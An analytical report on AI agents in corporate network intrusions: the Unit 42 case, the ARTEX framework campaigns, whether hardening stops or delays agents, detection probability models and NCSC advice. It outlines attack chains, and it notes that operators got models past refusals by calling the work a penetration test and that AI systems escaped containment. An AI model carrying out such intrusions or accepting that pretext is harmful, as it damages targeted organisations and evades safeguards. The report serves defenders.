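In September 2026, Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. It describes an attack on a large company whose internal network let AI agents move far through it. The human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, while specialised agents carried out the work and passed notes to one another in text files.

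The attacker got in through a service that the company had exposed to the internet, and could reach internal systems from there. The agents mapped those systems and found passwords and access tokens written into the company's source code. The tokens gave access to the secrets manager, a server that stores credentials for other programs. Master administrator credentials stored there gave the attacker full control of important systems. The attacker then used the company's automated software-building system to obtain keys to its cloud accounts, and ran AI models in those accounts at the company's expense.

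None of this required an undiscovered software flaw. Like the password server in Gudekli's case, the secrets manager controlled the most powerful accounts, yet an intruder could open it with a credential from a much less protected place. LAPS, Credential Guard and safe certificate templates would not have protected a token in a source file. Removing the tokens would have closed this route, and accepting them only from the machines that needed them might have closed it too.

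The attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud infrastructure, but the agents didn't get past the code repository's branch protection, which blocks changes that don't meet set conditions, such as a colleague's approval. The agents had defeated several other layers of defense in a few hours.

Unit 42 says the attack took under ten hours and estimates that people would have needed about two weeks, but it gives no basis for the second figure. Some of the information about the AI comes from the attacker, who described the models and frameworks during the ransom negotiations and had a reason to sound formidable. Other evidence came from files, including scripts that Unit 42 confidently judged to be AI-written and an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses that the agents left behind.

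### ARTEX and similar frameworks

A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. The operator gives ARTEX a goal, a planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out and record what they find in a shared graph, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies remain in use. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one packaged copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the user's computer.

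The best-documented campaign became visible because the attackers sometimes left their own server open to the internet. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group linked to China. According to Trent's summary of the findings, *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), one operation directed agents at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from October 17. The agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard has managed about 40.

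A person still directed the agents. The recovered transcripts contain instructions in Chinese, marked as human, to extract domain administrators' passwords or to list which machines had security software. The agents did the repetitive work between those instructions and tried another path when one failed.

The agents relied on old mistakes. One victim's system accepted identity assertions without checking their signatures. At another, the agents forged an administrator's token using an email server's data from 2022, which worked because nobody had changed the keys since. They also read LAPS passwords, presumably through an account with permission to look them up, and abused resource-based constrained delegation, in which the target's own directory object lists who may impersonate users to it.

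The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) adds that agents listed more than 110,000 directory objects, attacked service accounts by Kerberoasting, and copied the key that protects a domain's Kerberos tickets. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The operators mostly used cheap DeepSeek models, which did not refuse when told the work was a penetration test. The cases show how far agents get on networks with ordinary weaknesses when they run on less capable models than the ones that crossed Zero Energy.

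Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident-response business Mandiant, appeared the day after CrowdStrike's report and gives guidance on remediating these machine-speed intrusions. Google had reported in September that some of the more advanced attackers were moving from asking a chatbot for help to running agents. In one case, CyberInsider reports, a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

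It is unclear how much of the lateral movement agents do on their own. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to speed up the reconnaissance and the attacks on credentials and web applications that they already carried out. Cisco Talos expects autonomous lateral movement to be one of the next developments. But CrowdStrike describes the agents as already advancing through networks, and Claude did so in 2025. The companies may differ in what they count as autonomous, since a person who asks for domain administrators' passwords has chosen the target even if the agents find the route to it.

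### Did a hardened network stop an agent?

These reports describe individual controls that blocked specific moves, but none describes a thoroughly hardened network in which an agent got a foothold and then failed to go further.

The clearest example inside a Windows network is in the FBI's alert. Agents tried to reach domain controllers with stolen hashes and tickets, relayed logons and a remote management tool, and endpoint protection blocked them. The automated blocking worked, but we learn little about hardening from this, because on a network with strict tiers, the agents might have had no useful ticket to try. The FBI's list also combines observations from different intrusions, and agents elsewhere on the list copied a domain's ticket key, so we can't tell whether the blocked agents gave up or found another way.

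To avoid endpoint protection at a pharmaceutical company, the Chinese-linked group's operator told the agents to find Windows machines that didn't have CrowdStrike's sensor. Storm-0501 made similar checks by hand, but an agent can check every machine in the domain and loses nothing by doing so. If a company has the software on 95% of its 1,000 machines, the agent can still work from the other 50. Blocking that covers nearly every machine is therefore less useful against such an attacker than it sounds, whereas a logon right that the company has removed is also unavailable on the unprotected machines.

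Another possible example comes from a Mexican water utility. AI CERTs, summarising the security company Dragos, reports that an attacker with AI-written software tried to cross from the utility's office network into its industrial controls. The separation between the two may have stopped the attacker, but the attempt could also have failed because the attacker made a mistake or ran out of time.

The published figures differ too widely to show how often the agents failed. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of the 200 or more targeted organisations, which is less than 5%, but Trent also cites comments to the press that about 70% of the targets, or about 140, showed confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion. Nobody has published what defences the remaining targets had. Some may have had strong defences, and the operator may not have got round to others in 11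 days.

### The missing failures

Companies usually call in investigators after an attack has hurt them. Suppose that agents attack 1,000 companies, 200 of which have hardened their networks well. The agents reach the main servers at 10% of the hardened companies and 60% of the others, which makes 20 hardened victims and 480 others. Half of the attacks fail, but investigators see only successful ones, so their reports leave out the 180 hardened companies that stopped the agents.

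In this example, hardened companies make up 20% of targets but only 4% of victims, so hardening clearly helps. An investigator who sees only the victims doesn't know what share of targets were hardened. Microsoft's figures on tiers are weak evidence because they have the same gap.

Published accounts will also tend to credit endpoint protection more often than LAPS, tiers or firewalls, even if those other controls stop more intruders. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell endpoint protection, and their software sends them a record of each attack it blocks. When LAPS stops an intruder from reusing a local password, the only trace may be a failed logon in a file that nobody reads.

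A third bias affects which attacks we recognise as the work of agents. GTG-1002 used a model whose supplier monitored its use, the ARTEX operators exposed their server, and Unit 42's attacker talked about the tools. More careful attackers leave less evidence of AI, so the known cases may overrepresent careless or boastful attackers. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counted only seven confirmed incidents from November 2025 to August 2026, including both deliberate attacks and AI systems that escaped from containment. The FBI has no product to sell, but YAC News points out that most of the case detail in its alert comes from companies.

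Decoys could provide some of the missing records of failed attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers lack an empirical basis for judging the threat, and they recommend agent honeypots, which are fake systems built to attract autonomous attackers. A honeypot records agents that get stuck as well as those that succeed. Researchers could build several with different internal controls and compare how far real attackers' agents get in each. However, an agent that recognised the decoy might leave early, which could look as if a control had stopped it.

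### What the defenders advise

Much of the advice is ordinary hardening. According to Trent, CrowdStrike recommends checking the signatures on identity statements, limiting the permissions of cloud roles, updating internet-facing devices, changing long-lived keys and putting endpoint protection on every machine, including internal servers. Most of these steps close a route the agents used. Only the last requires the kind of product CrowdStrike sells, but the operator's search for unprotected machines is a good reason to take that step.

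Unit 42 also recommends requiring several people to review changes to infrastructure code, the type of control that held in its own case. For response, it mainly advises revoking credentials, ending sessions, stopping the software-building system and isolating cloud accounts all at once. The attacker had set up several overlapping ways back in, so closing them one by one would have given the agents time to restore the first while the team worked on the second. The drawback is that responding this way to a false alarm could completely stop the company's own work.

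Cisco Talos likewise stresses containment, because agents may move too fast for people to assess an alert and react. The FBI notes that ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, so it should often trigger an alert to act on.

Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* goes further and argues that if attackers use agents for 90% of an attack, security teams must use agents for 90% of their own work. The company sells such systems, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Faster response helps once an agent is inside, but deleting an access token from source code closes that route however fast the attacker is.

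## Whether hardening stops an AI agent or delays it

There are four plausible views of how much hardening achieves against AI agents: barriers hold against any attacker, friction loses its value when extra effort is easy for the attacker, delay is enough if someone is watching, and the question matters little while most networks are poorly hardened. A company can hold several at once, but each suggests spending money on different things.

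### Barriers hold against any attacker

An AI agent's persistence and low cost don't help it when hardening has removed the route it needs. For example, it can't use a local administrator's hash from one laptop to log in to another if every laptop has its own administrator password. TrustedSec compares this to payment card fraud. Chip cards made stolen card data harder to use, and criminals who got into a shop's payment system increasingly found nothing useful because the data was encrypted. TrustedSec argues that when attacks become cheaper, the lasting solution is usually a structural change like these rather than more intensive patching.

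Some evidence comes from protections inside software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine. Even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of protection.

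But the same model repeatedly gained full control of Linux machines, starting with an ordinary user's access, by combining two, three or four flaws. One of the protections it defeated places the kernel at a random location in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite something doesn't know what they are overwriting. Carlini and colleagues class this protection as a hard barrier. It can stop either kind of flaw alone, but the model got past it by using one flaw to learn the location and another to do the overwriting.

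### How one exception turns a barrier into a search

Company networks have a similar weakness, because almost every barrier has exceptions. The table sorts the main controls and lists an exception to each that would let an intruder get around it.

| Control | Barrier or friction | An exception that lets an intruder around it |
|---|---|---|
| Random local administrator passwords | Barrier to reusing a local hash | A support account that can read all the passwords |
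| Authentication policies for Tier 0 accounts | Barrier to using them from ordinary machines | An emergency account outside the policy |
| Managed service accounts | Friction, but so great that it works as a barrier | One old account with a password that somebody made up |
| Certificate templates that take names from the directory | Barrier to requesting a certificate in another name | One template that lets the requester choose |
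| Signing and channel binding | Barrier to relayed logons | One server that doesn't require them |
| Segmentation | Barrier to forbidden connections | A management server that can reach every machine |
| Credential Guard | Barrier to the known tools, friction against new flaws | A machine on which it is off |
| LSASS as a protected process | Friction | A machine upgraded from an older version of Windows |
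| Automatic blocking by EDR | Friction | A machine without the software |

Suppose a company applies its rules to 2,000 accounts, servers and templates, and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. These numbers are hypothetical, but 99.9% would be a good record for most companies. On average, the company will get two wrong, and the chance that it gets them all right is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. If two are wrong, an intruder who checks 100 of the 2,000 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, while an agent that checks all 2,000 will find both.

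An intruder can avoid the barrier by finding a place where it is missing, even if it still works everywhere else, and searching for such a gap takes an agent little effort. CISA's red teams repeatedly found such gaps, and the router mistake that Zorz describes gave the models on Zero Energy another.

The price of a search includes the attempts that fail. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug, cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

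### Friction loses its value when effort is cheap

Carlini and colleagues argue that some protections make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", and that models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Protections that only add friction may therefore become much weaker, while hard barriers remain important. The argument was about protections against software exploits. Applying it to company networks is an extension, but a natural one, because searching a network is also tedious.

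The cost of an attacker's effort has already fallen a long way. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) argues that a median cost of $168 per success on Zero Energy is unlikely to deter a motivated attacker. The cost may also keep falling. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, which also published Mittelsteadt and colleagues' report, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. If the amount of work an agent can do doubled at that rate, a control that made an intrusion take ten times as much work would lose its advantage in about 13 months. This estimate is crude, because doubling a model's capability may not halve the work that remains.

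Hardening measures differ enormously in how much they slow an attacker. An AI agent can easily get through hours of tedious work, so measures that add only that much won't stop it. But this ability makes no practical difference against a random 14-character password, which could still take more than 100,000 years to find even if guessing sped up from a billion tries a second to a million times that rate.

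Sophos, which sells endpoint protection, goes further and says "friction is where defenders win". It argues that every attacker must use a small set of techniques on a machine, so obstacles to those techniques affect a ransomware gang and an AI agent alike. This argument depends on what happens while attackers are trying to get through, and on whether anybody notices, because Sophos doesn't claim that the obstacles keep them out.

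### A search with and without detection

A calculation with invented numbers shows why detection matters so much. Suppose an intruder can try many independent routes, each with a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 18% after 20 tries (1 − 0.99^20) and about 87% after 200.

Now suppose that after each failed try there is also a probability d = 2% that defenders catch the intruder and stop the attack for good. Call the intruder's overall chance of success S. The first try works with probability p. If it fails and the defenders miss it, the intruder is back where they started, with the same chance S as before:

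S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 1% and d = 2%, S is 0.01 / 0.0298, or about 34%, even if the intruder has unlimited tries. If hardening cuts p to 0.1%, S falls to about 5%.

| Chance that a route works | Chance of being caught per failed try | 20 tries | 200 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 18% | 87% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1% | None | 2% | 18% | Approaches 100% |
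| 1% | 2% | 15% | 33% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

Without detection, this hardening only delays the intruder, who needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. Combined with detection, it prevents most attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a larger budget barely helps the intruder. Hardening can stop the intruder without detection only if the set of barriers is complete, which makes p zero.

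Better detection can substitute for hardening. If p stays at 1%, raising the chance of catching the intruder on each failed try from 2% to 20% also lowers S to about 5%.

The calculation assumes that defenders remove the attacker permanently. If the attacker can return twice, each time with a new foothold, their chance of succeeding at least once is about 71% at p = 1% and 14% at p = 0.1%.

### Where the independence assumption fails

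Real routes aren't independent. A company usually applies one policy to all its laptops, so an attack that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. Suppose that half of all networks have no open route, and that each try on the other half has a 2% chance of working. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 200 tries works is about 49% instead of 87%, and more tries can't raise it above 50%.

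An intruder's later attempts can have a better chance than its earlier ones, because an agent can learn from earlier attempts, as the Astra models did, and a password from one server may work on ten others.

The chances of detecting each failed try aren't independent either. A team that ignores its alerts will probably miss the intruder every time. If half of companies catch 4% of failed tries and the other half catch none, the average is still 2%, but an intruder with unlimited tries succeeds about 60% of the time instead of 34%. A good team, on the other hand, may look much harder after the first alarm. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to estimate a particular company's risk, but the difference between the rows with and without detection doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

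### Delay is enough if someone is watching

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assume that intruders will get in, and to prepare with layered defences, monitoring and a response plan. On this view, a company's barriers can be imperfect as long as they force an intruder to take many steps and people or software notice some of those steps.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances. One reason may be that the effect compounds over successive searches. With the invented numbers, doubling the chance of detection from 2% to 4% lowers the intruder's success on one search from 34% to 20%. If reaching the target takes four such searches in a row, the overall chance of success falls from about 1.3% to 0.2%.

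All this depends on how often an agent gives itself away and how quickly someone acts.

#### Are agents noisier than people?

The ARTEX agents' rapid commands suggest that defenders can detect AI agents. Sophos also points out that a defender who knows what to look for can see what an attacker does on a machine, whichever flaw the attacker used to get there.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect detection to become harder, though. An agent can vary its methods and write new code for each victim, so a signature taken from one attack may not match the next. Ordinary automated attacks lack this flexibility. A worm, for example, runs the same program on every machine it infects, so defenders can stop all copies with a single patch or signature. An agent may also stay below the level of activity that triggers an alert, or blend in with the AI agents that the company's staff use.

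However, agents probably still have to trade speed for stealth, as people do. An agent that tries one route a day needs more than six months for 200 tries, and in that time the company may install updates, change passwords and close some of the routes. Attackers with hundreds of targets have reason to prefer speed, so noisy intrusions may be the most common kind, but a spy who wants to get into one particular company can wait.

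#### Can defenders respond at machine speed?

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasons. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's agent often has no such signal. It also acts on systems the company is using, so a bad firewall rule can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. In one cyber range test, AI defenders caused this kind of damage by making every server unreachable.

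Carlini and colleagues are more optimistic about using models for the work around those decisions. They recommend that models sort alerts, summarise events and search for intruders while people investigate, because security teams can't hire enough staff to keep up with the attacks they expect. This is compatible with Chismon's position. Sorting alerts changes nothing on the network, so mistakes are easier to correct. However, a model that wrongly dismisses an alert can still let an intruder continue.

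For actions that change something, the NCSC suggests judging the risk by reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A company could reasonably let software isolate a clerk's laptop automatically, since that affects one person and is easy to undo, but require a person to approve disabling a domain controller, which affects everyone.

Hardening makes automatic response safer. When domain administrators log on from anywhere, software can't distinguish an intruder's logon from a legitimate one. Strict tiers forbid domain administrators' accounts on laptops, so a logon there breaks a rule, which is a much clearer signal than unusual behaviour. Software can then cut off the laptop immediately with little risk of interrupting legitimate work.

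### Can AI find and close the paths first?

Defenders can run the same search as attackers, as AISI did on a copy of its research platform. Carlini and colleagues recommend that companies start now with generally available models, which can also check cloud settings for mistakes and speed up migration from old systems.

When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. People had to check each report, tell the software's maintainers, and wait for a fix. Poor reports don't explain the backlog, since expert reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

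Models can do some of the repair work too. Experts typically take weeks to design a fix for a particular attack and check that it works without breaking anything. Frydman and colleagues aimed to replace this process, using separate agents to suggest, implement and criticise each change. Against a scripted attacker, this arrangement succeeded 4.4 times as often as a single agent. People would still decide whether to make the changes on a real network.

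Suppose a network has ten open routes, and the defenders' agent has a 90% chance of finding and closing each one. On average one route remains, and the chance that none remains is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This is the same tenfold improvement as in the search example, so the company still needs someone watching the network. Any remaining route may be hard for an attacker to find if they use a similar model, since the two models will tend to miss the same things. An attacker with a better model or a larger budget would be more likely to find it.

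Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult transition. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells the models, but there is a sensible reason for it, which is that software companies can look for flaws before they release a program. But a company with a 15-year-old directory full of forgotten permissions can't do the same, because the directory is already in use.

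### The question matters little while most networks are poorly hardened

An agent that can cross a hardened network has little need to do so if most victims leave easier routes open. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The title of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) makes the same point. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover and exploit.

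This is a good reason for most companies to fix the basics first, but they still need to ask whether hardening stops agents or only delays them, because cheap agents weaken the protection that came from being harder to attack than other companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents could pursue thousands of targets at once, so criminals may no longer have to choose the easy ones. Some organisations also hold secrets that a government wants enough to pursue even when other targets are easier. Hardening a network takes years, so these organisations have to decide now what will still work against later AI models.

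#### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh set out the British agency's response in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely out of date, and gives technical teams three priorities:

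1. Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it. Patch the others within hours and monitor them continuously for signs of compromise.
2. Take old systems off the internet if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. Until then, assume that an intruder may already control them.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and rehearsed incident response, and remove unsupported software.

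The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It says such attacks would probably be detectable, and warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expects models that anyone can download to become similarly capable during 2027, which gives companies some months to prepare.

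This advice mainly supports the view that poor hardening is the urgent problem. The NCSC says that none of it is new, and fromIT, a company that sells security services, reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the agency wants familiar measures carried out faster. The advice's emphasis on monitoring, isolation and recovery also fits the view that delaying an agent is enough if someone is watching the network.

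The order of the priorities suits a company that still has forgotten servers on the internet, since it doesn't have to contain intruders who never get in. But even fast patching doesn't fix unknown flaws, and a smaller internet presence doesn't help once an employee has opened a malicious attachment. A company that has already dealt with its internet-facing systems would gain more from searching its internal network for exceptions and making sure someone responds to alarms at night and on weekends.
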